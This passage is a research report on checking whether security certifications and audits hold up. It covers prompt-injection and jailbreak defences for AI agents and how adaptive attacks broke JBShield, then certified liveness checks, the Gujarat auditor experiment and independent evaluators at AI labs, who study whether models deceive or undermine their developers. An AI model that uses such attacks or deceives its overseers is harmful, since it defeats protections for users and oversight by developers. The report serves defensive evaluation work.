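| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The attack that takes account of the defence surprisingly did worse than the one that doesn't. The researchers suspect that its gentler wording persuaded the policy model but also made the agent less likely to obey. A real attacker could use whichever attack works better on each application, which gives a mean success rate of 4.8%, still less than a fifth of the undefended rate. Progent's developers had reported 1.0%, but they used a different model and more of the benchmark, so the difference doesn't reflect robustness alone.

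With the protection, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Successful attacks may therefore have fallen partly because the agent got less done overall. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one adaptive attack, on a weak agent, and that nobody has yet tested whether an attacker could succeed using only permitted actions.

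*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a more persistent attacker, a program that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. The program made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.02%, but the true limit is higher because they came from one program that learned as it went. The filter's task was also easy, since it only had to look for known secrets.

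A similar rule for the refund assistant could block the refund tool from paying until the warehouse has logged the return. A persuasive email might then make the assistant promise a refund, but the tool would not pay it. Many tasks have no such simple check. Narisetty and colleagues consider the hardest case to be an agent that must act on what an untrusted message says, for example by adding a meeting from an email to a calendar.

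*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a defence with one part that is proven and another that is only tested. In the first part, code outside the model labels each input by its source and uses only the trusted inputs to decide which actions to allow. Because the set of labels is finite, Shkolnikov could check every combination and prove that untrusted text cannot authorise an action. This part held under adaptive attack, though the proof assumes that the labels are correct and that nobody has tampered with the code. The second part tries to stop hidden instructions from distorting the model's answers. Its failure rate rose from 6% in ordinary tests to 13% under adaptive attack. Shkolnikov worked alone and tested his own system, so an outside attacker might find more weaknesses.

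Defences that try to recognise attacks have also improved, but there is more reason to be cautious about them. JBShield inspects a model's internal activity and blocks any prompt that shows signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, even for an attack they had adjusted to weaken the signs of harm. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) went through three versions of a new attack and reached an average success rate of 46.2%, with a maximum of 53.4%. They then built a replacement that inspects many layers of the model instead of one. Their best attack on it, designed with full knowledge of how it works, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing.

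That is a good result, but JBShield's developers had also tried an adaptive attack and failed to break their own defence. Surviving an attack described as "adaptive" is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust. It matters more who designed the attack, how long they spent on it and whether they had reason to want it to fail. The same caution applies to the defence in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), which checks both the prompt and the reply. It had the lowest attack success of the defences compared on both models, and not because it refused more often.

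### What the canaries measure

Fixed budgets and test sets still produce averages. The canaries that Jung and Szyller planted in the training data are a way of looking for the worst cases instead. To choose them, the researchers first trained an ordinary reference model. For each training picture *x*, they calculated

*s*(*x*) = *m*(*x*) − ε‖∇*m*(*x*)‖₁

Here *m*(*x*) is the reference model's margin for the true label over the runner-up. The second term estimates how much an attacker could reduce that margin by changing each colour value by up to ε. The pictures with the lowest scores became canaries, each deliberately mislabelled as its runner-up.

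For the defence discussed earlier, ordinary attacks succeeded 36.82% of the time and the canary attack 91.10% of the time. The 54-point difference is not a robustness gap, because the researchers chose the canaries for their fragility and pushed them towards their true labels instead of away from them. The canary rate also counts only the canaries whose false label the model had learned, which were 67.40% of the total, and this affects comparisons between defences. A model trained with another method, TRADES, had a canary rate of 64.29% but learned 98.00% of its false labels. As a share of all the canaries planted, the attack succeeded on about 61% for the first defence and 63% for TRADES. Neither denominator is obviously right, since a canary whose false label the model never learned may have been easy or hard to attack.

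The severity of the failures is more informative. For the first defence, 61.13% of the learned canaries returned to their true labels at half the usual limit, ε = 4/255, while many ordinary pictures withstood the full 8/255. A provider could use this test to find where its training method is weakest. An outside researcher cannot use it on a certified product, because it requires changing the training data and retraining the model. It therefore evaluates the training method rather than the particular model that the certificate covers.

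### Do mathematical certificates make a model secure?

The mathematical guarantees that Jung and Szyller tested also held for canaries, but they were much weaker than for ordinary pictures. With randomised smoothing, which adds random noise, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary pictures and 0.061 for canaries.

If *p*₁ is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the top label, *p*₂ is one for the runner-up, and σ is the strength of the noise, the certified radius is

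*r* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, *p*₁ = 90% and *p*₂ = 10%, the radius is about 0.32. No change smaller than that can alter the label, with distance measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such certificates do not yet imply security, mainly because a system in use receives only the picture that someone submits. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a cat so that the system labels it "dog", the altered picture can get a certificate too, which guarantees that small further changes will leave the label as "dog". Their extreme example is a useless classifier that can certify every picture because it gives them all the same label with the same confidence.

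They also point out that an attacker need not limit changes by the certificate's measure of distance. For a picture with *d* colour values, a radius of *r* in the measure above guarantees protection against changing every value at once only if each changes by at most *r*/√*d*. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values, so Jung and Szyller's average radius of 0.449 covers changes of about 2/255 to each value, while the usual test allows 8/255. Rotating the picture may fall outside the guarantee. An attacker can also learn from a certificate how far away the nearest successful change must be, which can guide the search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

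One reply is that partial protection is still better than none. Cullen and colleagues answer that the word "guarantee" may lead people to drop other precautions, so the overall effect could be negative. This is plausible, but they present no evidence of how users behave, and they say researchers should study it. Another reply is that the methods are still meant for specialists, who know the limits, and that clearer products can come later. They answer that managers and customers will see the same claims without knowing the limits.

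Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee has value for a clean, correctly labelled picture if the attacker stays within the radius. They disagree with supporters mostly about how often real attackers stay within such limits, which depends on the application. The software that calculates a guarantee can also be wrong. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a study that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

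### Tests of certified liveness checks

Face-recognition companies can already get certificates based on actual attacks. Many banks and websites ask new customers for a selfie and use software called a liveness check to decide whether it shows a live person or a "presentation attack", such as a printed photograph or a mask. Laboratories test these products against an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3. In 2020, a product from the company ID R&D passed a Level 2 test by the laboratory iBeta in which none of 1,500 attacks on two phones succeeded, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D passive biometric liveness detection passes Level 2 iBeta testing*. If the attacks were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.2%, but repeated attacks with the same few masks would provide much less evidence.

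The US Department of Homeland Security has since run its own tests. In the 2024 round, one "passive" system, which analyses an image without asking the user to do anything, detected every attack and was usable on several phones. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* identifies it as ID R&D's. This is the closest available example of an independent second test of a certified product. The company may have changed the product in the four years between the tests, so it isn't a full re-attack. The department also published the results without company names, and companies are more likely to identify themselves after a success.

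Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports wide differences between products in the department's next round, a less reassuring result for the market as a whole. Identy.io announced in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) that it was the only one of 18 vendors to let no attack through. If so, the other 17 each accepted at least one. Vendors choose which results to publicise. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, Aware drew attention to one product that blocked every attack in classes A and B and another that blocked every attack in class C.

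A product can also block attacks by rejecting too many genuine users, so a test has to measure both missed attacks and false rejections. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, photographed 634 volunteers with three phones and gave the images to nine commercial products. The vendors had set the products to reject about 1% of genuine users. In good light with staff helping, seven of the nine rejected fewer than 3% on every phone. Only four did so when volunteers took their own pictures with an automatic app, and only one did in dim light. Another product rejected nobody in good light but rejected 66% of genuine users with one phone in dim light.

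The study did not measure attacks, but it shows why a laboratory result may not hold in actual use. A bank whose customers complain about rejections will be tempted to make the check more lenient, which may let through more attacks than the certified setting did. A re-attack should therefore use the bank's setting, and also the certified one if they differ.

An attacker can bypass the camera by feeding a deepfake video directly into the data stream. A separate European standard, CEN/TS 18099, covers this kind of attack. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that one product passed. Biometric Update's *Academic deepfake research paper suggests liveness detection vulnerable* describes earlier research that used a tool called LiveBugger to attack commercial services with six deepfake programs, and found that many services were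 set up to catch older techniques. A successful attack of this kind would not contradict a certificate that covers only masks and photographs.

The government tests could provide the missing false-pass rate with little extra work. The organisers would need to ask each company which certificates its product holds and for which version, then publish the answers beside the anonymous results. The estimate would be rough with only 18 vendors. If 15 held a certificate and 3 of those fell below the required level, the 95% range for the false-pass rate would be about 7% to 45%.

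## Check the auditors' reports and incentives

Attacking a certified product doesn't show whether the auditor missed a flaw or concealed it. If the refund assistant's auditor got false refunds on 24 of 200 orders and reported only 3 of them, a researcher would have to repeat the auditor's measurements to discover the omission. It also helps to know whether auditors report differently when the client no longer chooses and pays them.

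### How to check an auditor's report

A back-check is an independent repeat of an auditor's measurement. For the refund assistant, a regulator would draw a random sample of finished audits without warning the auditors. A second tester would then rerun the auditor's recorded attacks on the certified version, with the same budget and the same rule for what counts as a false refund. Language models answer differently from run to run, so two honest testers could easily count 4 and 8 false refunds on the same 200 orders. But chance is an unlikely explanation if an auditor's figures are lower than the second tester's in report after report.

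A small sample can catch a habitual offender. If the regulator back-checks each report with 20% probability, the chance of checking at least one of an auditor's *k* false reports is 1 − 0.8^*k*, which is 67% for five and 89% for ten.

Back-checks reveal false reports but not why auditors write them. The obvious possible cause is auditor shopping, in which clients look for an auditor who will pass them. A researcher can test this by assigning auditors to some clients at random and letting other clients choose as usual.

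Shopping for an auditor raises the false-pass rate even if every auditor is honest. In the earlier invented example, 60 of the 200 applicants were weak, and auditors failed 60% of weak systems and 10% of robust ones. If each provider may try up to three auditors and the auditors' mistakes are independent, a weak system's chance of passing rises from 40% to 78% (1 − 0.6³). About 47 weak systems and 140 robust ones then get a certificate, and the false-pass rate rises from 16% to 25%. Real auditors tend to miss the same flaws, so the true rise would probably be smaller. A regulator could also discourage shopping by making providers register each audit before it starts.

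### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hired and paid. Auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sent their report to the plant and the state regulator.

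The rules were strict on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. By random draw, 240 stayed under the usual system and 233 got a new one with four changes:

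- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

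Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the usual system, whose auditors had no reason to expect it. This let the researchers compare reported readings with independent ones in both groups.

The most striking readings are for dust in boiler smoke. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, while the back-checks found 41%. Auditors also placed 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the back-checks found only 19% there, so most of the cluster existed only in the auditors' reports. Accurate readings could also cluster just below the limit, since a plant has little reason to clean up more than the law demands.

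The table covers all the air and water pollutants together. The figures follow from the paper's regression estimates.

| | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 81%. These figures also give a false-pass rate, counted in readings instead of plants. Under the usual system, at least 34% of the readings that auditors passed were really over the limit (28.8/84.5), compared with at least 8% under the new one. These are minimums because any reading an auditor wrongly reported as a violation would cancel out a false pass.

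The audit firms already knew how to measure pollution, and the improvement came from changing the terms of the job rather than from hiring better people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution at plants where it had been assigned and back-checked than at plants that had hired it.

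Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Honest reports might not have reduced pollution if the regulator had never acted on them.

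The experiment has some weaknesses. About three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year. Reweighting the data to allow for this reduces the estimated fall in false reports from 23 points to 19. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, so they may have caused some of the difference between audits and back-checks.

A bigger problem for anyone copying the reform is that the experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. A new study could separate the effects by drawing lots twice, once to choose which clients get an assigned auditor and again to choose which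 audits face back-checks.

### Back-checks without a meter

In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, so a false reading was fairly easy to recognise. But no instrument measures the true attack success rate of an AI system, because the rate depends on who is attacking and how hard they try.

Part of the method still carries over, and retesting works better than it does with smoke, which changes from day to day. The second tester can send exactly the same emails to an unchanged, saved copy of the refund assistant. This requires the auditor to keep a complete log and the provider to keep the certified version. A rerun would then expose an auditor who left out false refunds or never ran the tests.

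Repeating an auditor's attacks would not expose an auditor who deliberately chose weak ones, because they would fail again. Someone else would have to try new attacks, but a higher success rate might only mean that the second tester was more skilled. The Gujarat comparison of each firm with itself offers a way around this problem. Researchers could find auditors who work both for clients that chose them and for clients that a regulator randomly assigned to them, then have the same outside team attack the certified products of both groups. If an auditor missed more flaws in the products of clients that chose it, lack of skill would be an unlikely explanation. Differences between the clients might still affect the result, so the regulator should first decide at random which clients may choose their auditor.

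Looking for suspicious clusters of results just below a limit would be harder, because it needs many audits against the same numerical limit, and AI audits rarely have one. An honest provider can also produce a cluster by adjusting its product until it barely passes.

Some safety claims don't even have an agreed test to repeat. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, wants outside evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Readers would in effect do the back-checking, but how much they could check depends on how much evidence the company lets the evaluator publish.

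### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has enforced an audit requirement for AI hiring tools since 2023, but the audits test for bias, not resistance to attack. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor compare how often the tool favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. An employer could meet these requirements even if any applicant could fool the tool by hiding text in a CV.

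The law is still useful here because the New York State Comptroller reviewed the work of the city department that enforces it and published the results in December 2025. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's reviewers found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city also relied heavily on complaints, but about three quarters of the reviewers' test calls to its 311 helpline never reached the right department.

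The seventeen cases are only potential violations, because the law applies only when a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and an outsider often can't tell whether it does. They may also involve fewer than seventeen companies. The comparison covers whether employers met their duties under the law, not whether the auditors calculated bias correctly. Even so, the city seems to have overlooked many missing documents, which should be much easier to spot than false figures in documents that exist.

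### Who assesses the leading AI laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describe the arrangements that followed. In every case, the company being assessed chose the assessor, but the other terms vary considerably.

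| Assessor | Money and ties | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nonprofit that takes donations | Six people with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays it, and it is also a large customer | Less than METR | More limited rights than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
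| METR at OpenAI | As above | Records and saved versions of the model from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Nonprofit | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Same as METR at OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | The internals of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

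Most of this work is about whether models might deceive or undermine their developers. Only some of it, such as Accenture's tests of safeguards, concerns resistance to outside attackers.

Accenture is the closest to the old Gujarat arrangement. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic accepts that pooled or government money would be better than paying Accenture itself, but neither source exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too big to depend on a single client, but it has a lot of business to lose.

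METR's arrangement with Anthropic has already produced results, though they concern how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not attacks. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was therefore defensible, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

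METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So an assessor can still publicly disagree with the company that picked it.

The public can check very little of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, it said, the material could help other AI developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions affected the evidence behind them. Redaction mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.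 METR said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, those companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule in OpenAI's terms that bars Apollo Research from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, which would at least let readers know that something was missing, though not what.

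A company can also limit an assessment by narrowing its scope, which leaves it less to redact. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The two sides may have read their agreement differently. Other safety researchers had already told NPR that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

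OpenAI had also published a list of what it wanted assessors to test and the principles they should follow. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before publication. This is normal practice in computer security and protects users, as long as the company can't keep extending the deadline.

More such arrangements are coming. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they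 know what those standards require.

### Should the client pay?

The best argument for client-paid audits is that they give auditors more access. A developer controls the model and the logs and employs the staff who understand them, and it will show more to an assessor it trusts than most governments can currently force it to reveal. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private reports only because Anthropic gave it both. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that deep access for a few evaluators is the next best option.

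Supporters can also point to expertise and speed. Few people can attack a frontier model competently, and an auditor who knows last year's version will need less time to understand this year's. A company can hire that auditor as soon as it has a model to test, while a public body might still be arranging a contract when the next version comes out.

In Gujarat, by contrast, an auditor with a reputation for leniency got more work, and one who skipped the measurements could charge less. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, questions METR's independence on grounds that apply even if no money changes hands. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw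 its access at any time.

The company's power to withdraw access seems the most serious of these problems. Friendship may soften an auditor's judgement, but METR's published disagreement with Anthropic suggests that it hasn't always done so. Anthropic can, however, get rid of an auditor after an unfavourable finding, which a Gujarat plant under the new system could not do. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues' higher assurance levels, at which the auditor takes less and less on trust from the company, will be hard to reach through voluntary access alone.

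The Gujarat results also weaken the argument from expertise. Many of the same firms worked under both systems, so changing who chose and paid them did not require new experts. A similar system might work for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund and agree in advance on a list of assessors whom they trust with confidential material. A regulator would draw one from the list for each audit, and the developer could not dismiss that assessor before the report came out. With only a handful of qualified organisations, the draw would not be very random. Assessors might also go easy on a developer to stay on its list, so the regulator would have to control removals too.

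## Compare the security records of certified and uncertified products

Assigning auditors at random requires a regulator's cooperation, and attacking certified products requires skilled testers. A researcher who has neither can link an existing register of certificates to existing records of vulnerabilities, incidents or insurance claims, then compare certified products with uncertified ones, or higher levels of certification with lower ones. For the refund assistant, the records might be the fraud losses that shops reported to their insurers.

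A study of security records can cover thousands of products cheaply, and it counts real failures instead of staged ones. But a difference between certified and uncertified products can have several causes. Certification may have made the products safer, makers of safer products may have been more likely to seek it, or people may have looked harder for flaws in one group.

### Linking Common Criteria certificates to known flaws

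Under the Common Criteria scheme, an accredited laboratory evaluates an IT product against security requirements that the vendor selects, often from a template for that type of product. The evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) linked the scheme's public register, with 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, to the US National Vulnerability Database.

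The two sources share no product number, so the researchers wrote a program to match them by name:

1. It took the vendor, product title and version from each certificate.
2. It searched the database's catalogue of products for entries with the same vendor and the same major and minor version.
3. It compared the product names and accepted those that were similar enough.
4. It attached every vulnerability that the database lists for the accepted entries.

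Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89% of them correct. A stricter rule would have produced fewer false matches but missed more real ones.

The program found at least one known vulnerability for 88 active certificates (5.4%) and 274 archived ones (7.4%). These percentages are probably far too low, because the program found a catalogue entry of any kind for only 684 of the 5,356 certificates. The 362 certificates with a vulnerability make up 53% of those 684. That figure may be too high, since a product is more likely to have a catalogue entry if someone has reported a flaw in it.

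Smartcard makers don't use the public database as their main way of reporting flaws, and the researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities for the whole category, one of them the ROCA flaw in cryptographic chips. The researchers therefore left smartcards out of the analysis. Smartcards often hold high-level certificates, so including them would have made those levels look safer than the evidence supports. The totals of 1,631 and 3,725 apparently still include smartcards, which lowers the percentages further.

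Janovsky and colleagues call their count a lower bound, because many vulnerabilities never get a database entry and some entries don't list all the affected products. But some errors inflate the count. About one match in nine was wrong, and the program counted flaws in any part of a product, including parts the laboratory had not evaluated. One network camera was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. The count is therefore a reasonable minimum for flaws in the products people bought, but not for flaws that contradict a certificate.

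About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. Some of these may have been outside the evaluation's scope or relied on techniques unknown at the time, so laboratories did not necessarily miss them all. The other 41% were already public. Vendors may have patched many of them before the evaluation, but the public documents don't list patches. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public beforehand.

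The study's closest comparison with uncertified software is of the types of flaw. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold, were the most common, followed by failures to check input. Earlier research had found a similar mix in open-source projects. This suggests that certification doesn't eliminate any familiar kind of mistake, but it doesn't show how many mistakes each group has. The project continues to update its data, and anyone can download the set of vulnerabilities from sec-certs' *Vulnerability information* page.

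### Do higher assurance levels mean fewer flaws?

Common Criteria has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, which indicate how thoroughly the laboratory evaluated the product. Janovsky and colleagues compared each product's level with the number and average severity of the vulnerabilities that became public while its certificate was valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero if the two rankings are unrelated.

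The correlation between level and number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Between level and severity it was −0.28, so products at higher levels tended to have somewhat milder flaws. The requirement that covers the laboratory's own search for vulnerabilities had slightly stronger correlations, −0.08 with number and −0.34 with severity. Squaring the severity correlations shows that each accounts for only about 6% to 12% of the variation in the rankings, though the paper describes them as strong.

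The severity result also covers far fewer products, because a product without a recorded vulnerability has no average severity. The reported significance levels imply a sample of about 190, compared with 2,927 for the number of vulnerabilities. Product type may explain part of the result. Severity scores are higher for flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network, so the correlation could arise simply because products without a network connection tend to get higher certification levels. The published correlations do not adjust for product type.

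The study includes no uncertified products, so even a perfect correlation between certification level and number of vulnerabilities would not show the effect of certification itself. If certification at any level halved a product's vulnerabilities, that correlation could still be zero.

*A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, by Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, compares certified products that are under "maintenance" with certified products that are not. Under maintenance, a vendor pays to keep a certificate valid for new versions of a product, and a laboratory reviews only the changes. Among databases certified at about level 4, 25% of those under maintenance had a known vulnerability, compared with 85% of those that were not.

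Maintenance may well help, because without it, fixing a known flaw changes the product and technically voids the certificate, so a vendor can keep the certificate valid only by leaving the flaw in place. But vendors that pay for maintenance may also be more careful, and recently updated versions have had less time to accumulate reported flaws. The sample was also small. The researchers matched the products by hand, and their chart of such databases under the latest version of the standard has only 13 entries.

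### When the worse sites seek the seal

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that certified websites were worse than uncertified ones. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of website privacy seals in the 2000s, certified sites that met its rules on handling personal information. Edelman checked about half a million popular sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form to measure the junk mail that followed, and installed each site's downloads on an isolated virtual computer to look for spyware. The study also covered a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, a network of American business associations.

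| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman proves that this is true exactly when certified sites are more trustworthy than uncertified ones. Based on the table, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, so the seal was weak evidence that a site was untrustworthy.

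Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, meaning that the worst candidates have the most reason to apply. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site that makes its money from spyware gains a lot and will apply if the checks are easy to pass. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites said about themselves, earned a fee from each site it certified, and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. The trend over time fits this explanation. Of the 319 sites that had the seal in January 1999, SiteAdvisor later rated 2.2% untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 that had it in January 2006. But Edelman had to judge the older members by their recent behaviour, since nobody had tested them in 1999.

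Certified sites might also have failed more tests simply because they had more forms and downloads to test. When Edelman compared only sites with these features, the negative association with the TRUSTe seal shrank by about half but remained statistically significant.

BBBOnLine had stricter requirements, including membership of a local bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints, but its better result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only three of its 287 sites were bad, so the 95% range for its rate is about 0.4% to 3.0%, which includes the 2.5% rate for sites without the seal. The paper states that the good result also holds among sites with forms or downloads, but its table gives a negative coefficient there, which would mean that the certified sites did worse. That result isn't statistically significant either. BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants, so a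 strict seal may have trouble attracting enough customers.

In response to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that about 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. Of four bad sites that Edelman had named, two had since left the programme, and TRUSTe said that a third, FunWebProducts, had never held a certificate and was on its public list by mistake.

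Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two former members had held their certificates for at least 8 and 13 months, and that the list apparently also included six near-copies of FunWebProducts. The mistake shows that even an issuer's own register can be wrong, which matters to anyone who links records. But correcting it would lower the rate only from 5.4% to 4.7%, even if all seven sites were among the 50 bad ones and none was really certified.

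The objection about SiteAdvisor is stronger, because its ratings covered spam and spyware, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. Still, most visitors would probably expect a "trust" seal to rule out spyware. Neither the ratings nor the certification measured whether the sites could withstand hackers.

TRUSTe and Edelman could both be right. If every applicant had to make changes, the programme may have improved sites that started out much worse than others and were still worse afterwards. A comparison at one point in time cannot separate that improvement from the difference in starting points.

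### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The most favourable figures come from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme for basic security. It requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the standard certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews the answers. For the "Plus" version, an assessor also tests some of the organisation's systems.

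UK officials have published three comparisons of insurance claims under the Cyber Essentials scheme, each with a higher figure than the last. *Annual Review 2022* (2022), from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes certified small and medium-sized firms as 60% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The following year's review reported 80% fewer claims among certified organisations than among those with the same policy but no certificate, according to *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, commissioned. By November 2024 the figure was 92%, according to Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, written for the NCSC. In a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, which the UK government published, a minister said that officials could now "prove" that the scheme improved security.

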